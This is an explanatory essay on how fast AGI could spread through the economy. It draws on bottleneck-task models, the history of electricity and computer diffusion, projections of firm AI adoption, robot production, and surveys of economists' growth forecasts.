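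In **hospitals**, AGI could immediately summarise records, suggest diagnoses and draft reports. Redesigning hospital processes would be harder, because departments would have to share data and change who decides what. A model can halve the time a radiologist spends on a report, but a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign the report. For AGI to work unsupervised, regulators would have to accept a diagnosis without a doctor's signature, and the hospital or the developer would have to accept liability for mistakes. Washing and lifting patients would still require people or very dependable robots, and some patients would refuse the robots.

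**Factories** have used robots for decades to weld and paint cars. AGI could plan production, order parts, diagnose faults and write new programs for those robots. But software can't add a missing sensor or arm, so redesigned processes would require buying equipment and stopping the line to install it. Physical barriers affect 86% of machine operators' work. OODA Loop's *2026 and the Rise of Humanoid Robots* reports that humanoid robots able to do some jobs by themselves, such as Agility Robotics' Digit, often work in areas separate from people. To work safely alongside people, robots would need to reliably detect anyone nearby.

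**Construction** would change first in the office, where AGI could prepare designs, cost estimates and permit applications. It would do little at first for concrete finishers. The 2026 agents could not take over any of their tasks, even partly. Every site is different, and rain, mud and other trades get in the way. A builder might make more of the house in a factory, but would still need a crew to assemble it and an engineer or inspector to approve it. Farms have the advantage of large, open fields and machines that already steer by satellite, but delicate fruit and sick animals would remain difficult to handle.

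These differences between sectors also mean that full integration would come later worldwide than in one rich country. Tasks that can be at least partly delegated to AI make up 48.7% of work in high-income countries but 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people farm, build and carry things.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and those in shortest supply hold back the rest. For example, excellent building plans are useless without concrete. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the tasks in shortest supply "weak links". They are also known as bottleneck tasks.

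A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts produced in each task:

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/y over all tasks)

Here y is the amount produced in one task. At first, workers are spread evenly and y is 1 everywhere, so output is also 1. Machines then take over a share p of the tasks and produce unlimited amounts, which makes 1/y zero for those tasks. If the workers who used to do them stay where they are, the remaining tasks still have a y of 1, and

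output = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

If those workers instead spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, each of these has 1/(1 − p) times as many workers as before and produces that much more. Output becomes

output = 1 ÷ (1 − p)²

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

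When machines produce unlimited amounts of nearly everything, total output is still finite because people do the remaining tasks. Automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by 10 if workers keep working, and automating the next 9% multiplies it by 10 again. A few tasks that are hard to automate can therefore prevent most of the possible gain.

Moving workers matters just as much. When 90% of tasks are automated, nine out of ten workers add nothing by staying on those tasks. If they all move to the remaining work, output rises another tenfold.

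The same arithmetic can apply within one job. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses it to explain why radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016. If software took over three-quarters of a radiologist's tasks, the radiologist could spend all day on the remaining quarter, and output would rise up to 16-fold in the model. Once a car can drive itself, an Uber driver has no other tasks to turn to, so Jones expects drivers' wages to fall.

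### Is the model realistic?

The results are very sensitive to the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 partly because studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital usually find values of about 0.4 to 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If machines could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

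Matthew Barnett's estimate, as *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes it, depends heavily on the elasticity. He found that people could do about 34% of tasks remotely and treated these as the tasks AI could automate. If AI increased the remote workforce a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5 to 3 times with an elasticity of 0.5. The model above gives 1.5 times if workers stay and 2.3 times if they move. Barnett based the higher elasticity on the switch to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many meetings moved online then, but that is weak evidence that more online work could make up for a shortage of physical work such as plumbing.

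The model leaves out many constraints. Tasks differ in importance, machines are limited and cost money, and an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician. A building site may not have room for ten times as many workers. In practice, the early gains would probably be closer to the figures for workers who stay, and would grow as people retrained.

It also keeps the list of tasks fixed and leaves out how fast machines take them over. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this objection to Jones's work. Historically, about 2% of the tasks that people still did moved to machines each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks would take 35 years, and automating 90% would take 115. Bayesian Investor argues that general-purpose AI could take over the bottlenecks too, after which the elasticity would no longer matter. A 2026 model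 by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Both sides accept that bottlenecks matter while they last. Jones himself writes that large gains require automating "the vast majority of the weak links". The two sides disagree about how quickly a general AI could do that, and for physical work the speed depends on robots.

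### Robots and physical work

The tasks still to be automated after AGI arrives will probably include many that people find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Human sight, balance and grip improved over millions of years of evolution, which did not prepare people for chess or algebra, so chess and algebra have been easier for machines to match. The LEAP panel's median AGI date of 2050 covers only non-physical work. LEAP surveyed the panel about robotics in a separate wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

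Better AI would help robots. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), progress will depend on high-quality training data and on combining large AI models with simulations and an understanding of the physical world. The report describes humanoid robots as promising for specialised industrial and healthcare roles, which are only a small part of the work people can do.

Full integration would also require better robots. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the forecaster Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoid robots experimental because they use too much energy, move slowly, cost a lot and lack good perception and dexterity. He still thinks their potential is almost unlimited once the technology matures. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is August 2030 for a robot that can build one without help.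 Only 19 people contributed to that forecast, and assembling standard parts is easier than jobs such as rewiring an old house.

Once a suitable robot exists, companies have to build it in large numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that billions of people do physical work and that robots can't be copied like software. An October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) gives an estimate, from 23 forecasters, of 3.47 million humanoid robots sold for household tasks before 2031. The estimate is very rough, but it is far smaller than the number of people who do physical work.

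Suppose factories build one million capable robots in 2030. If production doubles every year, they will have built a billion by the end of 2039. If it grows by 50% a year, they will reach a billion in 2045. A robot that works day and night could replace more than one person, so fewer than a billion might be enough, but robots wear out. AGI could design better robots and factories, but building them would still require mines, motors and construction crews. Even if AGI arrived before 2030, people could therefore still be doing much of the physical work until the late 2030s or beyond.

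Some physical tasks might never move to machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates two reasons for this. People may keep a task because automating it costs too much, or because no machine can do it at any cost. Only the second reason would remain if computing power were unlimited. The paper assumes without proof that there are essential physical tasks no machine can do. But human bodies are physical systems that already do these tasks, so high cost seems a more likely obstacle than impossibility.

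### Why do researchers date the automation of occupations so late?

AI Impacts' respondents expect full automation of labor (FAOL) decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but these obstacles don't explain the gap if respondents read both questions literally. Physical work can't account for it because HLMI also includes every physical task, and slow adoption can't because AI Impacts told them to consider only feasibility.

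Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, don't know what caused the gap, but they describe some differences between the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. Respondents answered the HLMI question without these steps. People who have just thought about a job that is hard to automate are likely to give a late date for all jobs.

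Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this probably explains much less. The 2023 forecast for HLMI, which reaches 50% in 2047, closely follows an exponential curve. If respondents saw a 20% chance of a disruption that prevented HLMI altogether, dropping the assumption would move their 50% date only to about 2057. To move it to 2116, the date they gave for FAOL, they would have to see about a 46% chance of such a disruption.

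The wording may also have affected the answers. "Machine intelligence" suggests thinking, so some respondents may have overlooked physical work such as plumbing when they answered the HLMI question, while "occupation" suggests a person with customers, a licence and a boss. If so, the HLMI date is partly a forecast of AGI without robots, and the FAOL date is partly a forecast of AGI's spread through the economy. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by asking respondents what they had in mind.

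Another result from the 2023 survey supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own field had progressed towards human-level performance since they entered it. At the same rate, the remaining progress would take a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, progress in a research field doesn't show that AI is ready to replace workers, and respondents may have misjudged how much progress is left.

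The list of hard occupations seems the best explanation for at least part of the gap, because it showed respondents the most difficult cases just before they answered. Bottlenecks are real, but they should delay both milestones. FAOL is also a poor substitute for a date of full integration. It could come later than full integration, because it requires machines that can do every job, or earlier, because it does not require anyone to buy them.

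### Could every sector ever be fully integrated?

Some occupations will probably never be fully automated, because some work depends on a human doing it. People still watch sprinters, for example, even though a motorcycle is faster. Jones suggests that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as music, art and sport. AI Impacts left the advantage of being human out of its questions.

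Laws requiring a human are less permanent than preferences for one. A country could let AI sign radiology reports once it had a good enough safety record, but keep human judges because voters consider them more legitimate. Another country might do the opposite. These choices would affect when AI could operate unsupervised, even if every country had the same technology.

If people keep even a few essential tasks, those tasks could become very important to the economy. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, people do a small set of tasks forever. Machines make everything else so cheap that labor's share of national income eventually rises to 100%, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

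A sector could be fully integrated, in the sense that its processes have been redesigned around AGI, and still keep some roles for people. A theatre could use AGI for its lighting, accounts and ticket sales and still have human actors, and a court could use it to search evidence while a judge decides the case. To make the forecast testable, a forecaster could count a sector as integrated when redesigned processes produce 90% of its output, and apply that standard to each country separately. The 90% is arbitrary, but without a threshold, a single business that didn't use AGI could keep its sector from ever counting as fully integrated.

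## How quickly could AGI spread through the economy?

Earlier technologies took decades to go from invention to full integration, which requires firms to reorganise their workplaces. AI is spreading among firms faster than electricity spread through factories. If the share of US firms using AI keeps rising along the usual S-shaped curve, it will pass 50% around the end of 2029 and 90% in late 2035, though many of those firms may have reorganised very little by then. AGI could also speed up the reorganisation by doing much of the work involved. That would help offices more than workplaces that depend on buildings and machines.

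### Why electric factories took forty years

Public power stations opened in the early 1880s. Yet in 1899 electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990).

The economic gains from electricity came later still. The amount that US manufacturers produced from a given quantity of labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929 (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Over those ten years, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the increase.

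In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. Many owners electrified by using motors to turn sections of the same shafts, which saved some energy but left the factory's layout unchanged. The larger gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine, a change that Devine (1983) traces from 1880 to 1930 in *From Shafts to Wires*. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in lighter buildings whose walls no longer had to support the shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

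All this required a new factory, and the old ones still worked. Replacing them was unprofitable until electricity became much cheaper, after about 1914. Investment then boomed in the 1920s. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but changes nothing else is at about the same stage as a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shafts.

Changes in the labor market, as well as electricity, contributed to the productivity growth of the 1920s. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped make industrial labor 50–70% more expensive, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. Many new recruits had finished high school, which David and Wright think made them easier to train for a succession of new routines.

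Britain electrified its factories later than the United States. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories had caught up and were about as electrified as American ones. British firms could copy a design the Americans had already worked out. But British manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, partly because schools and training had not changed to suit the new factories. Countries that adopt AGI late might likewise install it quickly and still gain less from it.

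### The computer puzzle

By the late 1980s computers were common in American offices, but productivity was growing more slowly than before. David's explanation was that firms were still at an early stage of using them. In 1979 computers and other office machines supplied at most 1.5% of the services US businesses got from their equipment. By 1990 the figure was 13.8%. David and Wright consider the economy of that time about as computerised as American factories were electrified around 1900.

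They also blame the design of the personal computer. It was meant for every purpose, so it did not closely fit any particular job, and each business had to work out how to use it. Chatbots have the same weakness, but an AGI might not, since it could learn the job and adapt to it.

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David later defended the comparison between computers and electricity against sceptics who thought the two had little in common. But he and Wright warn against using the electricity curve to predict the path of computers, because that path depends on business and policy decisions that nobody has made yet. The same warning applies to AGI. The history gives good reason to expect a delay but doesn't show how long it will be.

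### How long countries have waited for new technologies

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They inferred when use began from the shape of its growth in each country, which is steep at first and then flattens. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The journal version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45 years.

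Newer technologies spread faster. On average, countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so neither the internet nor postwar globalisation started it.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies, including some from this century:

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag |
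|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies account for most of the recent speed-up, while technologies that require new power plants or vehicles still took decades to spread. Electric cars took 23 years longer than personal computers, although both have the same invention date in this data. AGI would be digital, but in many sectors it would need robots and other physical equipment.

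Fink and colleagues give a headline figure of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which 3G networks averaged seven years and 4G only two. They also fitted a trend to all the technologies:

ln(lag in years) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

The formula gives a lag of about seven and a half years for a technology invented in 2030. But it shouldn't be extrapolated far. When Fink and colleagues fitted rich and poor countries separately, the two lines crossed around 1980, which would mean that poor countries have adopted later inventions before rich ones did. Evidence on individual technologies shows no such reversal.

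An adoption lag also ends when a country starts to use a technology, long before most people have it. After adoption, developing countries used the 31 technologies about 53% as intensively as rich ones. The 4G data measure access, in terms of the levels of integration described earlier, because they count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Developing countries score 35% higher than rich ones on 4G, but this is weak evidence that they use it more.

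### The argument that AI is normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

Slides by Narayanan give examples of four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users try the products, for instance by making simple apps, and finally people and organisations adapt what they do. A better model speeds up the first step and perhaps the second. The last two depend on how quickly people learn, managers reorganise and governments change rules.

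Safety is one reason the later steps are slow. According to Prospect magazine, Narayanan and Kapoor studied systems that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that they often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations occur on roads. Both products had to work almost every time before anyone could rely on them, and a good average test result could not establish that they would.

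The argument doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called the surge strange because one product should not change anyone's view of the next few decades. By the same reasoning, an impressive model such as GPT-6 Astra doesn't refute their argument. Evidence against it would have to come from the later steps, for example if hospitals or insurers reorganised within a year or two of getting a new tool.

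In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems logically right, since the early years of something unprecedented could look much like the early years of electricity. How quickly AGI spreads may depend on whether it could take over the work of adapting organisations to AI. For example, an AGI might be able to redesign a factory, which electricity could not do.

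### How much firms use AI now

The best regular measure of AI use by businesses is a US Census Bureau survey. About 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Individuals took up AI much faster, as ChatGPT's growth in its first two months showed.

Surveys of larger or more technical firms give higher figures. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy in mid-2026. Most of the questionnaires probably reached a chief executive or another senior manager, and 67.3% of respondents used AI at least several times a week. But large firms were overrepresented, and a manager may use a chatbot every day even if the firm's factory doesn't use AI at all. On average, the firms used 2.2 of the six kinds of AI application listed in the survey.

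McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who reported that AI had any effect on earnings stayed at 37%, as one would expect if most firms were adding AI without otherwise changing how they work.

Even where AI could already help, people often don't use it. Wan and colleagues compared their estimates of potential time savings with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Claude use was low for 79% of the tasks on which they estimated a chatbot could save a lot of time. Some workers may use ChatGPT or another rival for these tasks, so the true share with low AI use is probably smaller.

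Software shows what can happen when people do use it heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose research MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Suppose that coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed. If s is coding's share of the work behind a release, then

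1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ 2.8) = 1.3

which gives an s of 36%. On that assumption, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to test the software, agree on what it should do and approve it. Some of the extra code may also have been of little value, in which case the calculation overstates how much faster useful coding became. The flat downloads are a separate problem. Customers have limited time and attention, and more software doesn't give them more of either.

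### A projection from the Census figures

New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its ceiling. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of use grow at a constant rate:

odds = share of firms using AI ÷ share not using it

The odds were 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.22 in November 2025 and 0.22 ÷ 0.78 = 0.28 in July 2026. That is growth of 28% in eight months, or 46% a year. Half of firms use AI when the odds reach 1, and 90% do when they reach 9:

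Half: ln(1 ÷ 0.282) ÷ ln(1.46) = 3.4 years, or about the end of 2029

90%: ln(9 ÷ 0.282) ÷ ln(1.46) = 9.2 years, or late 2035

Two points are a very weak basis for a forecast ten years ahead. Any curve with two adjustable numbers will pass through them exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The result also changes a great deal with small changes in the data or the shape of the curve:

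| Assumption | Half of firms | 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, 18% and 22% | End of 2029 | Late 2035 |
| Logistic curve, 17.6% and 22.4% | Spring 2029 | Early 2034 |
| Logistic curve, 18.4% and 21.6% | Autumn 2030 | Early 2038 |
| Straight line, six percentage points a year | Early 2031 | Late 2037 |
| Logistic curve that levels off at 80% | Spring 2030 | Never |

The figures in the second and third rows round to the same 18% and 22%, but their dates for reaching 90% are four years apart. Ordinary sampling error could add to that difference.

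Still, the pace of AI adoption can be compared with electricity's. Figures for 1899, 1919 and 1929 show that the ratio of electric to non-electric power in factories grew by about 15% a year throughout, taking electricity's share from 5% to 80% in 30 years. At the pace of the Census figures, the share of firms using AI would rise by the same amount in about 11.5 years. The comparison is biased in AI's favor, because the electricity figures measure how much of the power in factories was electric, while a firm can count as an AI user without relying on AI for much of its work.

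The logistic curve isn't suitable for projecting that deeper kind of use. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that how intensively people use a technology does not follow the curve. Estimating when firms will have redesigned their processes therefore requires adding a separate delay. If every firm took five years after first using AI to reorganise around it, 90% of firms would have done so by late 2040, or by late 2045 if it took ten years. Nobody has measured this delay for AI, and some firms will never reorganise.

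The projection also assumes that AI remains roughly the kind of product that firms bought in 2025 and 2026. If AGI arrives partway through the projected period, firms will have a much stronger reason to adopt it, and those using AI by then will already have some of the accounts, data and habits they need.

### Why AGI could spread faster

An AGI could join a firm much as a remote worker does, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to learn what electricity could do and then redesign the work around it. A company that can hire a bookkeeper in another city already has the email, shared files and written instructions that an AGI would need. It could give the AGI one job, check the results, and reorganise later. The first gains would come much sooner as a result, but the larger ones would still have to wait for the reorganisation.

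AGI would also be cheaper to train than people. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers and each takes six months to learn the job. Training them takes 500 person-years, and the insurer has to repeat some of it whenever people leave. An AGI that could learn on the job would need to learn it only once, and the insurer could then run as many copies as it could afford. It could also test one copy before deploying the rest. Confidentiality would limit copying between firms, however. A law firm would not want a competitor to use an AGI that had learned about its clients, so each firm might have to train its own version.

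Unlike earlier technologies, AGI could do much of its own installation. It could connect old databases, convert records, write instructions for staff and propose how to reorganise a department. Firms now pay consultants and programmers for this work, which smaller firms often can't afford. If AGI made such projects cheap, businesses that would otherwise have waited years could start them sooner.

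New firms could adopt AGI faster than established ones because they have no old processes to replace. An accounting firm that used AGI from its first day might undercut its rivals and force them to adapt. Similarly, in the 1920s, companies got the most from electricity by building new plants. Starting fresh with AGI would work best in industries where a new firm needs few licences, little equipment and no established reputation.

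However, managers may not accept the comparison with a remote worker. Rost and Stephany asked the German managers to imagine needing extra capacity for a long time, and randomly varied whether the extra work was standardised or complex. Managers who imagined complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee. They also considered human oversight more important, though only by 0.15 points. The managers were thinking of today's AI, and an AGI that handled complex work well should persuade some of them. But they would first need evidence that it did, and the results of complex work can take a long time to judge.

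### What would still slow it down

Computing capacity could be the first limit. Chan and colleagues think one company could run several million AI researchers, but that is few compared with the world's workforce. If all AI companies together can run the equivalent of 20 million workers when AGI arrives, and capacity triples every year, it would reach one billion in about three and a half years. If capacity grows only 1.5-fold a year, as in the slowdown considered earlier, that would take more than nine and a half years.

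While capacity is scarce, AGI will go to whoever pays most for it. AI companies would probably keep much of it for their own research, and banks would outbid schools. Even with enough capacity, AGI as LEAP defines it may cost up to five times as much as human labor, and few employers would pay that for ordinary work. If the cost halved every year, it would match the cost of human labor within about 2.3 years.

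AGI can't shorten every legal delay. It could draft an application to a medical regulator in an afternoon, but the regulator might still want a year of results from real patients. Copying also creates a new liability problem, because a flaw in an AGI could simultaneously affect every hospital that used it, while a doctor's mistake affects only that doctor's patients. Insurers and regulators therefore have reason to demand more evidence than they would for one new employee. Electricity needed political changes too. Power became cheap partly because utilities escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks.

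Governments could instead speed up the spread of AGI, for example by accepting each other's safety tests or by deciding in advance who pays when an AGI causes harm. Competition between countries might encourage this. Britain's experience with electricity suggests that a country that waits could catch up quickly once it changed its rules, because other countries would already have found out which uses work.

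Physical capital will probably cause the longest delays. Suppose that AGI arrives at the start of 2032 and that industrial firms get its full benefit only in plants designed for it. If they replace 5% of the remaining old plants each year, half of the old plants will still be in use in mid-2045. AGI could raise the replacement rate by making new plants much more profitable, as cheap power and expensive labor did in the 1920s. But even at 15% a year, replacing 90% of the old plants would take until early 2046.

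## What do economists expect and governments plan for the 2030s?

Most economists expect AI to change the economy slowly, even if the technology improves quickly. In a survey published in March 2026, the median economist forecast US growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the recent rate. In some growth models, the economy grows more than 20% a year once AI can do about a third of all work. The difference between these forecasts depends mainly on how many tasks AI takes over and how fast. Governments have set targets for the use of AI by 2030 and 2035, but these targets don't require AGI.

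### The March 2026 survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, only 147 (3%) finished. The economists who took part were younger, more European and less published than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for some of these differences.

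Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, similar to LEAP's. In the moderate one, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so the rapid scenario would satisfy many definitions of AGI. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

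The table gives the median economist's forecasts for the United States. Growth rates are averages over the five years before the date shown. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labor and capital don't explain.

| Measure | Recent figure | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
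| Growth in total factor productivity per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 40.0% | 24.2% | 62.0% |

The economists' 2.5% growth forecast is optimistic compared with others. Of nine official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, eight were lower, at 1.9–2.1%. The two available for the late 2040s were only 1.3% and 1.6%, because an ageing population slows growth. The economists presumably expect AI to make up much of the difference.

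The survey had no question about 2040, but its growth rates can be used to estimate the size of the US economy that year. At 2.5% a year, the economy would be 45% larger in 2040 than in 2025. If growth instead rose gradually from 3.3% to 3.5%, as in the rapid scenario, the economy would be 64% larger. That is only 13% bigger than the economists expect, even though AI would have outperformed people at most tasks for ten years.

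The employment forecasts change more. In the rapid scenario, labor force participation falls by seven percentage points from 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues attribute 2.8 points to ageing and other causes, because participation falls by that much in the slow scenario too. Applied to about 270 million adults, the remaining 4.2 points come to 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. Unemployment rises much less because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Combining the two medians roughly implies that the share of adults with a job falls from about 60% in 2025 to 52% in 2050.

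The economists were also unsure of their forecasts. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7% a year. The median respondent from AI companies and policy organisations forecast 5.3%, well above the economists' 3.5% but far below the 30% that some researchers call explosive growth.

### Do economists doubt the AI or its effects?

The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to how slowly earlier technologies such as electricity spread. They also mentioned trade wars, declining immigration, and shortages of chips and energy. Some thought growth could suffer in the rapid scenario if many people left the workforce, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific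 breakthroughs.

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly disagree about how good AI will get and largely agree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, then compared the variation between scenarios with the variation within them. The medians show roughly why. Assuming rapid progress raises the median growth forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point, while the 80% range within that scenario is six points wide. An economist who knew that AI would progress rapidly would still be very unsure about growth.

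But the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2050, and this difference would appear in the survey as disagreement about economics. Cunningham's explanation could therefore account for more of the long-range disagreement than the analysis suggests. This problem affects the 2030 forecasts less, but by then firms would have had little time to use the new abilities.

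### How many work hours will AI assist?

LEAP's experts expect AI to spread through work faster than the economists in the March survey do. LEAP's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, confirms the forecast of 18% of US work hours in 2030 and adds that the median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The economists forecast 10.1%, just above that level. The economists' profession probably doesn't explain the difference, because LEAP found no systematic gap between its own economists and its other experts.

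LEAP's forecast may also be too low because of the starting point the panelists saw. They read in the survey that AI assisted with 2% of work hours in 2024. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6–6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who answered 18% because they expected ninefold growth would have answered 37% from the newer midpoint, but one who chose 18% because it sounded plausible might not have changed their answer.

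For 2040, a straight line between the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives about 25% of work hours. This says little about output, however, because an assisted hour could be much more productive or hardly different. Suppose AI makes each assisted hour 25% more productive. If the share of assisted hours rises from 4.1% to 18%, total output rises by

(0.18 − 0.041) × 0.25 = 3.5%

Spread over six years, that adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. This would be a large gain for an advanced economy but far from explosive growth, even with AI assisting in nearly a fifth of all work.

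### How important will AI be by 2040?

LEAP has also asked panelists to rate AI on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies' effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

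| Level AI reaches by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, comparable to electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, comparable to agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average probabilities from April and May 2026. Experts therefore gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Of everyone who answered both times, including members of the public, 11% lowered their forecast by more than one level.

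AI could be as important as electricity and growth could still be 2.5%, because the growth of the past century already includes the effects of electricity, cars and computers. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, US GDP has grown by an average of about 3% a year since 1947. Another technology of that importance might only keep growth near its usual rate, especially while the workforce is ageing. Level 10 is much harder to reconcile with ordinary growth, though a technology could in principle change society that much by 2040 before most of the economic gains arrived.

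### Acemoglu's small estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. That year he calculated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, is the published version. His method rests on a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

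As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he took the first number from two earlier studies. One found that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and the other provided an estimate that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. A gain of 0.66% then implies an average cost saving of about 14%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 = 0.0064, or about 0.6%

The result is small because the share of tasks is small. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu excluded work that involves a lot of contact with the physical world, such as construction, and work in which social interaction is central, such as psychiatry. He thought AI could help doctors with diagnosis, but only if it became much more reliable than the language models of that time.

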